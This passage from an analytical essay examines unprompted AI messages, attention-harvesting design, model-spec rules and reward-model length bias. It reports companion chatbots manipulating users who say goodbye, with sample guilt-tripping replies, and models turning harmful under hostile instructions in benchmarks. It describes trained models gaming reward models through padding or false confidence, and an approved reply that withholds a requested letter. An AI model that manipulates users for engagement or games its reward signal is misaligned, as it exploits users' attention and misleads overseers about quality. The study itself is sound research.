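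This fits the laboratory evidence on natural breaks in a task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the suggestions also differed in content. Some offered a review of finished code, while others retried an edit the developer had just turned down, and developers might have disliked the retries whenever they came. Developers can also open a suggestion without using it. Only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them.

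Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion when the assistant started the conversation, and 101 seconds when they started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed suggestions need less effort to understand. But the assistant's unprompted suggestions may have been easier to begin with, since people tend to ask for help with hard problems, while the assistant offered tidier code.

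Two-thirds of the developers thought that the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but the study had no comparison group. Activity also dropped from 18 machines on the first day to 8 on the fifth. Because the numbers are so small and some of the researchers worked for JetBrains, which makes the software, the study is better evidence of which moments annoy people than of whether a proactive assistant makes them better off.

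### The case for silence, and the reply to it

One can argue from this evidence that an assistant should message users only in reply. Users can ask it a question at any time, but they can't get back the attention they gave to a useless message. The offers in Lu and colleagues' test were wrong at least half the time, and people who keep getting irrelevant alerts become worse at noticing relevant ones. Unrequested help can also imply that the user was struggling.

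An assistant that speaks only when asked also protects privacy, because one that volunteers messages has to monitor the user even when it has nothing to contribute. Lu and colleagues collected keystrokes, clipboard contents and web browsing for their test, and Liu and colleagues warn that file names and search queries pass through a system like theirs. Users who never wanted the suggestions give up this data and get no benefit.

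OpenAI made the opposite case when it launched Pulse, writing that asking for help is "limited by what you know to ask for" and always leaves the next step to the user. This is a good point, even though a company has its own reasons for wanting people to open its app every morning. Someone filling in their first tax return may not know there is anything to ask, while an accountant knows which questions to ask. An assistant that waits for questions will therefore help the accountant more, even though the first-time filer needs more help. People also can't ask about an email they haven't opened.

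One developer in Kuo and colleagues' study was following the official guide to a piece of software when the assistant pointed out that loading a file might cause an error. The developer hadn't noticed the problem and was unlikely to ask whether the guide had left something out.

The two sides are mostly thinking of different messages. The case for silence is strongest for suggestions, such as a tidier way to write some code or a variety of tomato to try. Silence is a good default for these because they lose little by waiting, and the assistant can leave them in a briefing or a list for when the user wants ideas. The case for speaking up is strongest when a fact is new to the user, relevant to something they are already committed to, and useful only for a short time, so silence is a bad default for such facts.

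### A deadline, a heart rate and a wrong price

Suppose a user has until five o'clock on Friday to claim £600 from their travel insurer, and has forgotten. If the assistant only speaks when asked, they lose the money, because people don't ask about things they have forgotten. But if it spots the deadline on Monday, it has no reason to interrupt them, and one line in Tuesday's briefing will probably do. If it still can't find a claim on Friday afternoon, and the form takes 20 minutes, it should send a notification well before 4:40. "I can't find a record of your claim" is better wording than "You haven't claimed", since the user may have claimed by phone.

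If the assistant notices only on Saturday, telling the user is no longer urgent, so it should first find out whether the insurer accepts late claims. If the insurer does, the user has a new deadline and needs to hear about it in time. If not, the assistant can mention the missed deadline in the next briefing, so that the user stops counting on the £600.

It is harder to decide whether to send an unrequested message about health data. Suppose a user's watch shows their resting heart rate climbing from 58 to 71 beats a minute over a month. They can't feel the change, so they won't ask about it. It might be due to a cold, a new medicine or poor sleep, or occasionally be the first sign of an illness. If 2 in every 100 people with this pattern had something that a doctor would treat, a warning would help those 2 and worry the other 98, some of them for weeks. The time it takes to read the warning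 hardly matters here, and the user can't tell which group they are in.

People differ over whether they would want to know, so the assistant should ask them once, when they first connect the watch. The question takes a few seconds to answer, and they are already thinking about their health at that point. According to OpenAI, a scheduled task in ChatGPT can currently read a person's health data, but a new reading can't trigger one. Users who want to hear about a change have to think of setting up a regular check, and those who do are likely to be the ones who were already worried.

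If the user has agreed to such messages, the assistant should give the measurement, the period and one sensible step: "Your resting heart rate has averaged 71 this week, up from 58 a month ago. If you can't think of a reason, such as a cold or a new medicine, it's worth mentioning to your doctor." The assistant can send this in the morning, because a message at eleven at night would keep the user awake with no benefit while the doctor's surgery is closed.

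The case for speaking up unasked is clearest when the user is about to make a mistake at work. For example, a saleswoman is about to email a customer a price of £4,800, but the price in her notes is £48,000. She won't ask the assistant to check because she thinks the price is right. She can check the warning in five seconds, but if she sends the email, she may have to honour the lower price or have an embarrassing conversation.

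An assistant that interrupts to warn about mistakes has to be selective about what counts as one. Google Labs' example of a justified interruption is "You are about to push code to production", meaning to release it to real users. This warning is very useful to a programmer who is doing so by accident, but one who releases code on purpose five times a day already knows this and will soon dismiss the warning unread. "This is going to real users, but its last test failed" gives that programmer a reason to stop. A comment on the code's style can wait until after the commit.

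## Attention taken for the company's benefit

The assistants described so far were trying to help, even when they wasted the user's time. But a company can gain from messages that do little for the user, if they get the user to chat for longer, buy something or come back tomorrow. "Your flight now leaves from gate 12" is useful to a traveller, while "I keep thinking about your trip! Want to hear a strange fact about Lisbon?" mainly benefits a company that earns more when people chat more.

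Many messages serve both the user and the company. "Time for your Spanish practice" helps a learner keep going and also brings them back to the app. One way to separate the two purposes is to ask whether the assistant would still send the message if the company gained nothing from it. It would still send a reminder the learner asked for, but probably not one triggered by three days away from the app.

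### Why such a message might wrong the user

The expected-value rule already excludes most of these messages, because they take more from the user than they give. But it permits one that the user enjoys enough to make up for the time. A stronger argument holds that even this message can wrong them:

1. A person's attention is limited, and directing it is part of running their own life.
2. A message sent mainly to increase use directs that attention to someone else's ends.
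3. The user has not agreed to this.
4. So the message wrongs the user, even if they enjoy it.

The first premise draws on *The Citizen is the Product*, a chapter of Williams's book *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018). Williams argues that when we pay attention to one thing, we give up everything else we could have attended to. We may lose a night's sleep to an extra hour on social media, or miss a talk with an anxious child to watch another television episode.

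Williams compares attention to three lights. The spotlight is on whatever a person is doing now, starlight lets them steer by their longer-term goals and values, and daylight lets them reflect on which goals to have. Measures such as resumption lag capture only the spotlight. A chatbot that fills someone's evenings might never interrupt a task but still keep them from their goal of learning the piano that year. Williams offers the lights as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a scientific claim.

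Enjoyment might not excuse the message. Suppose a guest has a lovely evening, then learns that the friend who kept urging them to stay was earning money for every extra hour. The guest may not regret the evening but can still resent the friend. Few people resent a bar for playing good music to keep its customers, because they know the bar is trying to make money. An assistant is more like the friend, since it appears to be working for the user, who has less reason to be on guard.

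The argument therefore depends largely on whether the user has consented. It no longer applies when someone asks an assistant to tempt them into practising Spanish, because they have agreed to it. Clicking "accept" on long terms of service is much weaker evidence of agreement.

### Potato chips and salad

A company can't conclude that people want to chat for an hour just because they do so without being forced. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host won't refill it. A host who judges only by what guests eat will refill it and make things worse.

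Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self, and shows them a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each item, there is a probability q that the considered self wants another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one before the considered self can decide. The average number of items in a session is then

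1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part counts the items the considered self wanted, and the second counts the extra ones. Suppose that each wanted item is worth 2 to the user, and that the time any item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere:

| | Wanted items | Extra items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 80%, p = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| q = 80%, p = 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
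| q = 80%, p = 80% | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| q = 80%, p = 90% | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |
| q = 89%, p = 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The user stays for nine items on two of these products but gets nine times as much value from one as from the other. A company that measured only session length couldn't tell the two products apart.

At 14 items, the session leaves the user worse off. The user's considered self decides whether to open the app, so a user who foresees such a session will stay away. As the app becomes more tempting, use rises steadily and then suddenly stops, as when someone deletes an account they used every day.

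The company in this model can make this mistake without being greedy, because it only wants to make its users happy. The model also doesn't imply that heavy use is bad. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a host can safely keep refilling the salad. A company needs evidence beyond usage to know whether heavy use is good for its users. It could, for example, ask them the next day whether they are glad they stayed.

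### Holding people back at goodbye

A user who says goodbye has clearly stated a considered preference to leave. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, often respond by trying to change the user's mind. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o pose as a user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye.

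Two people checked the replies for tactics such as guilt, hints of something still to come, or carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them from fiction and role-play, but Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to use them.

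The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
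| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every type of manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than a plain goodbye did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing" replies, and anger explained some of people's responses to the other types, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one person whose chatbot had described grabbing their arm offered to return "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

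The last column suggests that competition won't fix the problem. Needy and forceful replies put people off, but the reply that kept them longest put them off no more than a plain goodbye did, so a company that tracked only cancellations would have no reason to remove that reply.

Participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, so they may have had nothing else they needed to do. The longest average delay was under two minutes, and people using an assistant for work may be less willing to linger. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can stay in a conversation without expecting to enjoy it.

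### Whether restraint is paternalistic

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user's considered preferences are their real ones. One objection is that someone who meant to go to bed at ten but chatted until midnight may be glad of it the next day, and a company that decides which of their preferences is real seems to be overruling them.

But leaving out a hook doesn't overrule users, who can keep talking to the assistant for as long as they like. The objection about paternalism is stronger against break reminders, which ChatGPT began showing during long sessions in August 2025. The pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break, and someone absorbed in useful work may find it distracting and condescending. Letting users choose whether and when to get reminders would avoid most of the paternalism and still help those who lose track of time.

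### Chatbots that write first

A company can also try to bring back people who have left. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to message people unprompted on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The project aimed to draw users back and keep more of them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a bot could write only if the user had sent at least five messages in 14 days, and could send only one follow-up.

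These limits would prevent the worst pestering by any one bot, but a person who had chatted with ten bots could still hear from all ten. The limits may not have covered every bot, either. NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers* quotes Lila Shroff, a writer at *The Atlantic*, who clicked through the profiles of 20 AI bots on Instagram and then got a message from every one, including "Hey, babe. Miss me?"

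That message contains no news and is unrelated to anything she had asked for, so it seems to serve only Meta. The company has a financial reason to want such conversations. In October 2025 it announced what Fortune (2025) called the first large-scale step toward making AI chats part of its core advertising business.

### Testing models for manipulation

Two tests have tried to measure how readily AI models work against their users in this way. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looked for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people against their own intentions. It gave 14 models 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour, and used three AI models to judge the answers.

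Kran and colleagues define "user retention" as fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. The judges found it in 77% of answers to the prompts for that category, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. These rates don't measure how often models try to keep people talking, since a model could score badly by calling itself the user's friend and still let them leave at once. The prompts also invited the behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably far lower.

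"Brand bias" means favouring the developer's own products, which is closer to selling. It averaged 29%, but ranged from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. The judges may have had the same bias, since Gemini found less brand bias in its own family's answers than the other two judges did. All the models are now at least two years old.

HumaneBench, by Building Humane Technology, covers respect for attention more directly. According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, the testers gave 15 models 800 realistic situations, such as a teenager worried about their body, under three conditions: default settings, an instruction to put the user's well-being first, and an instruction to disregard it.

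With the last of these, 67% of the models turned to actively harmful behaviour, according to TechCrunch's *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human well-being*. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 held up. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for the lowest score on respecting attention. This condition can arise in practice because any company that builds a product on someone else's model can write the model's instructions, and one sentence in them could make a considerate assistant clingy.

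ForkLog, a news site, describes the models' behaviour under normal conditions as acceptable, while BambooHR, a software company, reports that nearly all of them failed to respect users' attention even then. Both can be true if models protect attention less than other parts of users' well-being.

### Paying for a free assistant

Running an assistant is expensive, and if users don't pay for it, someone else has to. That is a good reason to allow advertising, but not to use hooks. A labelled ad below a finished answer takes only a glance, and users can see what they are giving in return for the service. OpenAI lets people on ChatGPT's free tier turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day. Users can't refuse a hook in the same way, because it works only if they don't recognise it.

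OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company's goal "isn't to hold your attention", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are better evidence of the product's value to users than session length, because the user's considered self decides whether to come back. Return visits would be much worse evidence if the company sent messages to tempt people back.

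Advertising made this commitment harder to keep. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers and that the company would not optimize for time spent. Reece (2026), a blogger, replied that once a company makes money from ads, "it's hard not to optimize for more ads". Ads appear with answers, so more answers create more places for ads, even if nobody at OpenAI is measuring time spent. Subscriptions give the company a different incentive, since a subscriber who gets what they need in one message costs less to serve than one who needs five.

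ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. By late October they were available in 89 countries. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a language model interprets the conversation to choose the ads. A newer format can show product pictures while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image, when they have little else to look at.

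The August figure comes to less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. If ads took ten seconds a day, they would take about an hour a year. Many users see no ads, so the income from each person who does see them is higher, but it may still be little money for an hour of someone's attention. OpenAI's two statements include no figures outsiders could use to check whether it is keeping its promises.

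### The offer at the end of an answer

An assistant that ends with an offer of further help may be saving the user a step or trying to get another message. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's models, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing". Its examples included "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". The first is nearly always a hook, but the second can introduce a useful offer, such as "If you want, I can put these dates in your calendar." Filtering out every "If you want" would remove the useful offers along with the hooks.

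A better test is whether the assistant is holding back something it could have told the user. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. "Want to know the one mistake that makes the stain permanent?" holds back information, as does "Before you go, I want to say one more thing". If the mistake matters, the answer should include it: "Don't use hot water, which can set the stain." Offering to put dates in a calendar is different, because the user may not want that extra work done and knows exactly what is being offered.

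Even an honest offer of further help takes attention. If an offer takes 4 seconds to read and saves a minute when the user accepts, it is worth making only if the chance of acceptance is above about 7%. If an assistant adds an offer to every answer, the chance will often be lower than that, particularly after simple questions. When the user has just written "Thanks, that's all", the chance is close to zero, and the assistant should not make another offer.

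## How to state the norm in rules for an assistant

If a developer wants an assistant to leave out padding, hooks and needless questions, it helps to write down exactly what that means. Several AI companies now publish a model specification, or model spec, describing how they want their models to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that these documents are increasingly important but that there is little independent guidance on writing them.

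OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation. Users and developers can override a user-level rule, but only by explicitly asking. Even a hint, such as a user's casual tone, can override a guideline, which is the weakest kind of rule.

### OpenAI's rules in October 2025

The main rule on length was a guideline, "Be thorough but efficient". OpenAI wanted detailed answers and finished work, such as a complete email rather than part of one, but without redundant text, which wastes users' time and developers' money. The model was supposed to leave out excessive hedging, disclaimers, reminders that it is an AI, and any apology after the first.

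In another guideline, OpenAI asked the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to search files or the web before asking. The model should usually attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result. For example, if someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction.

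If someone wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should first ask what kind of card they want. OpenAI's sample reply asks about the tone, shared memories and the husband's qualities at once. The user might find it easier to respond to two short sample openings for the card.

Under OpenAI's rules, an agent didn't have to pause for steps that the request clearly required, but it had to get confirmation for anything else. For longer tasks, OpenAI wanted the agent and the user to agree in advance on a "scope of autonomy". In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The agent replies with six points, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for a single approval. The list takes longer to read than an ordinary approval request, but it replaces separate ones for the flights, the hotel and the transfers. OpenAI also warned against scopes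 so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything.

The rules closest to the subject of unprompted contact concerned remarks within a conversation. The model shouldn't make personal comments that nobody asked for. If the user said goodbye, it should say goodbye without asking whether they needed anything else. These rules don't settle when an assistant may send a notification.

Some of OpenAI's style rules encouraged the model to take up more of the user's attention. Under "Be curious", OpenAI rejected a short explanation of why planets orbit the sun, which it considered accurate but detached. It approved a longer one that ended with a question about what else in astronomy the user had been thinking about. But in its rules for voice conversations, it treated a similar closing question about chimpanzees as a mistake.

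Curiosity was a user-level rule and efficiency was only a guideline, so the rule that produced extra questions had more authority. Another user-level rule, "Have conversational sense", partly offset this by calling for short answers to simple questions and for questions that do more than keep the conversation going.

### What changed in October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The model should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and work carefully. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance, and style should now adapt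 to what people prefer. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the remaining rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

The guideline on efficiency was part of the style guidance, so it may well have been removed with the rest of that guidance. The guideline on questions and assumptions was in the chapter on truth-seeking, and at least some of its substance survives. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reports that the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if possible, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. Covering every reading can take more of the user's time than stating one assumption. For example, about half of a list of colleges in both Rochesters is useless to someone who meant only one of them.

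The update also removed some encouragement to write more, since "Be curious" is no longer a separate section. The overall effect on length depends on how OpenAI finds out what people prefer. People in the study of health conversations said they valued longer answers even though they often skimmed them, so a model that adapts to stated preferences could become wordier.

The new Spec also gives the model more reasons to speak up. OpenAI wants it to consider how a user might feel on reflection, for example whether they might regret sending an angry email. This could prevent harm, but almost any request has some consequence the user may have overlooked. Without a threshold for how serious the consequence must be, the model could justify commenting on nearly everything.

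OpenAI made a less visible change to its rule on side effects, which are the unintended results of a model's actions. In 2025, the rule was at root level, and OpenAI's examples of side effects included generating text, because this can use up the user's time and money. Mowshowitz points out that the rule is now at user level, so a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, though according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference.

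### A rule, a limit, a setting or a principle

A developer can state the norm as a fixed rule, a numerical limit, a setting that the user controls, or a principle that the model applies with its own judgement. These differ in how much the user can predict and how easily anyone can recognise a violation:

| | Example | What the user can predict | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | At most one question per reply | No reply will contain a list of questions | A reply with two questions |
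| Numerical limit | At most three optional questions per task | The most questions a task can bring | A fourth optional question |
| User's setting | Notifications only between 8 and 9 a.m. | What they chose | A notification at noon |
| Principle | "Respect the user's time" | Little about any one reply | A reply that informed reviewers agree wasted time |

Fixed rules work badly when many cases need an exception. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Rome but doesn't mention the date or the departure city. If a rule limits the agent to one question per reply, it has to either interrupt the user twice or combine two questions into one, such as "When are you flying, and from where?" A fixed rule is better when exceptions are rare and mistakes are serious, such as "Never make a non-refundable purchase without approval".

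A numerical limit is easy to check but can replace one demand on the user's attention with another. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a developer limits replies to 1,024 tokens, and the user asks for changes to a file that is longer than that. The model should send the first part and ask the user to type "continue", which adds an exchange.

A model can also meet a word limit without saving the user time, for instance by answering a yes-or-no question in 140 words when the limit is 150. An agent limited to three questions may use them all before a more important one comes up. A limit on questions should therefore cover only optional ones, not approval requests or questions about irreversible actions.

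Settings work well for notifications, because users know best when they want to hear from an assistant. But a user has to find the setting, understand it and remember it. Someone who chose "brief answers" for recipes in March may get a dangerously brief answer about a medicine in June. In Cahyono's tests, such a stored preference made models leave out critical points. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec partly addresses this by telling the model not to overgeneralize from a user's history. It is also much harder to check whether an answer was "brief" than whether a notification came at noon.

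A principle covers cases that nobody anticipated, but it leaves the user dependent on the model's judgement. An overconfident model will conclude that it doesn't need to ask. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action. If he is right, Anthropic relies more on judgement than OpenAI does. He thinks that OpenAI's update, if anything, widened the difference.

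OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that explicit rules reduce variation between similar cases and make a model's behaviour easier to understand. But OpenAI accepts that rules can't capture everything that matters, especially as models become more autonomous.

A developer can combine several forms. A fixed rule is best for actions that can't be undone, and a setting for unprompted messages. A limit on optional questions is a useful safeguard in case the model misjudges their value. Answer length is best left to a principle, because the right length varies too much between questions.

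### A sample norm

The following is an illustration and not any company's wording:

> Include what the user needs to act on the answer or check it, and leave out the rest unless they ask for more. Before asking a question, look for the answer in what the user has shared, and if a wrong guess would be easy to correct, guess and say so. Get approval for any action that spends money, affects other people or is hard to undo, unless the user has already given it. Send an unrequested message only if it contains news that matters to the user's plans and can't wait, or if they have agreed to such messages. Mention any serious danger, however short an answer the user wants. Never withhold information, ignore a goodbye or contact the user again to keep them talking, even if a developer asks for it.

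The draft rules in Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* put more weight on asking, so an assistant following them would often ask clarifying questions before advising on a decision. The sample norm would lead to much the same behaviour for important decisions, because a wrong guess about someone's circumstances is hard to correct once they have acted on the advice.

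If a user asks for a long answer, the assistant should write one. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives the example of a user who wants every week between late November 2023 and early May 2024 written out. The model should produce the whole list, however tedious, because the user asked for it. But the assistant should not pad an answer when a user asks for detail. If a user wants "a detailed explanation" of a contract clause that has only two consequences, the assistant should explain both fully and then stop.

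**A duty to warn.** Suppose a user asks for short answers without warnings, then asks how long to cook dried kidney beans in a slow cooker. "Eight hours on low" is short, but following it could make them ill. Under the norm, the assistant should add, "Boil them for 30 minutes first, because a slow cooker may not destroy the toxin in raw beans." It should not add a warning about the hot lid, because the danger isn't serious and the user will already know about it.

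An assistant can warn a user without delaying the work. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user who plans to quit the next day asks for a resignation letter. In the approved reply, the assistant reminds them that they are saving for a home and suggests other options before drafting anything. The reminder may be valuable, but withholding the letter makes the user ask again. The assistant could write the letter and put one sentence about the savings above it, since a draft does no harm until the user sends it.

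Suppose the user planning the London trip approves the $4,000 budget and adds, "Don't bother me again until it's booked." The best itinerary comes to $4,150. The agent has to ask, because the user has approved only $4,000. It can make the interruption worthwhile by giving the user what they need to decide: "The trip comes to $4,150. Should I book it, or take a hotel 15 minutes further away and pay $3,900?"

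Suppose a company builds an app on someone else's model and tells the model to end every answer with a question that keeps the user talking. OpenAI's 2025 Spec offered only partial protection against this. A root-level rule barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI on its own initiative, and another commitment ruled out using models for manipulation. But the rule against questions that merely keep a conversation going was only user-level, so a developer's instructions could override it.

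OpenAI gave developers this latitude partly because it trusted that those who imposed overly restrictive rules on users would be less competitive. That reasoning is weaker for hooks, because in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, the reply that kept people longest after a goodbye didn't make them more likely to want to quit the app. OpenAI also says it is committed to optimizing responses for users' benefit rather than for time on site that doesn't benefit them, but this concerns OpenAI's own intentions. The last sentence of the sample norm therefore has to outrank developers' instructions.

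The norm still lets developers ask for longer conversations that help the user. A maths tutor that gives hints instead of the solution takes more of a student's time, but the student is there to learn. The assistant can't see a developer's motives, so the norm lists three things the assistant can recognise: withholding information, ignoring a goodbye and contacting the user again.

### Whether the principle is too vague

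One objection to a principle such as "respect the user's time" is that it is too vague to follow or check. Two sensible people can read the same answer and disagree about whether it wasted the reader's time, and a model can claim that almost any answer respects the principle. OpenAI similarly argues that if "be helpful and safe" were the only rule, people would have no way to debate where the model should draw the line, and the model would decide by itself.

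This is a good argument against using the principle alone. To address this, OpenAI adds more specific rules and worked examples, and it compares the combination to a constitution with case law. The examples have to be hard enough to be useful. Mowshowitz complains that many in the new Spec have obvious answers and so give no guidance in difficult cases.

A more useful example might involve a user who asks whether a café is open on Monday. The café's website lists Monday hours of 8 to 4 but doesn't mention that this Monday is a public holiday. "Yes, 8 to 4" is too short, because the user may make a wasted trip. Listing the hours for the whole week would be too long. "Normally from 8 to 4, but Monday is a public holiday, so phone first" is about right. A model or a reviewer can learn from this example that a doubt belongs in the answer if it might change what the user does.

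Testers can also check whether models follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with AI judges grading the answers. It found significant and consistent discrepancies between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. In the main analysis, each developer's own judge graded that developer's models against its guidelines. A low grade could therefore mean that the model broke the rule, or that the model and the judge interpreted it differently. A difference in interpretation is also useful to the developer, because it shows that the rule needs clearer wording or another example.

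Some disagreement will remain, but much of it will be about small amounts of attention. If informed reviewers can't agree on whether a sentence was worth reading, leaving it in probably takes only a few seconds of the user's time. Misjudging a close call about a payment or a deleted file could do far more damage, which is why the sample norm has a firm rule for payments and deletions.

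## How to train an assistant to respect attention

A written norm has no effect unless training teaches the model to follow it, and the usual training can teach the opposite. The reward model learns from raters who compare pairs of answers. Their task is to read both, so a long answer doesn't take time they wanted for something else.

### Why training on preferences produces long answers

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model turns this mild preference into a small bonus for length. But the assistant learns to maximize its score, and adding a paragraph is much easier than being right more often. It can therefore learn to write the longer answer almost every time, making its answers longer without making them better.

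By 2024, researchers had shown that rewards rose with the length of an answer and that the trained models became wordy. This happened both with a separate reward model and with training directly on preferred and rejected answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) credits these findings to Singhal and colleagues and Park and colleagues.

Developers responded by removing the preference for length from their training data, and some of them went too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a concise correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias would score the correct solution above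 the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one was padded.

| How often the correct solution scored higher | Concise | Padded | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

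The oldest model, DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the two solutions were about the same length. Its 84% score on padded solutions came from their length rather than the maths. The four newer models were biased towards shorter solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was concise, and 44% of the time when it was padded.

Padding should lower an answer's score, but not by more than getting the sum wrong does. The newer models don't always favour short answers. On a broader set of answers, Skywork-Llama-8B tended to score longer ones higher, perhaps because many of them were better.

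### Taking length out of the score

Fein and colleagues corrected the bias without retraining the reward models. Just before a reward model gives its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over the padded solutions and over the concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from every answer:

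h′ = h − (p·h)p

If h were just (3, 5) and p were (1, 0), h′ would be (0, 5). The first number, which carried the information about length, becomes zero, and the second is unchanged.

The last column of the table shows that the correction closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models. Their accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point. DeBERTa ended up guessing, as it had before the correction. On a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, the share of correct picks rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

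The same reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", they scored it above a wrong one about 23 percentage points less often on average. A model trained on such scores would learn to replace "Probably 2019, but I'm not certain" with "2019".

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

A more direct remedy is to subtract something for every word. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with

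reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times at each of three settings of λ. These are the averages without the penalty and with the largest one:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
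| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |

The answers became 34 tokens shorter, as intended, which saves about six seconds of reading at 250 words a minute. But the model was also wrong more often and sounded more confident. YapBench doesn't check whether replies are correct, so it would show only the improvement in length. A developer who tested only multiple-choice questions would also have missed these problems, because accuracy on those questions didn't change.

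Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a correction stops the model from earning reward through one flaw, the model earns it through another. Hedges add words, and reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty gives the model a second reason to cut them. The penalty might also lead the model to agree with users more. In 14,375 answers to people who had behaved badly in a personal dispute, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. In the training experiment, though, the penalty didn't make the model measurably more likely to give in to users.

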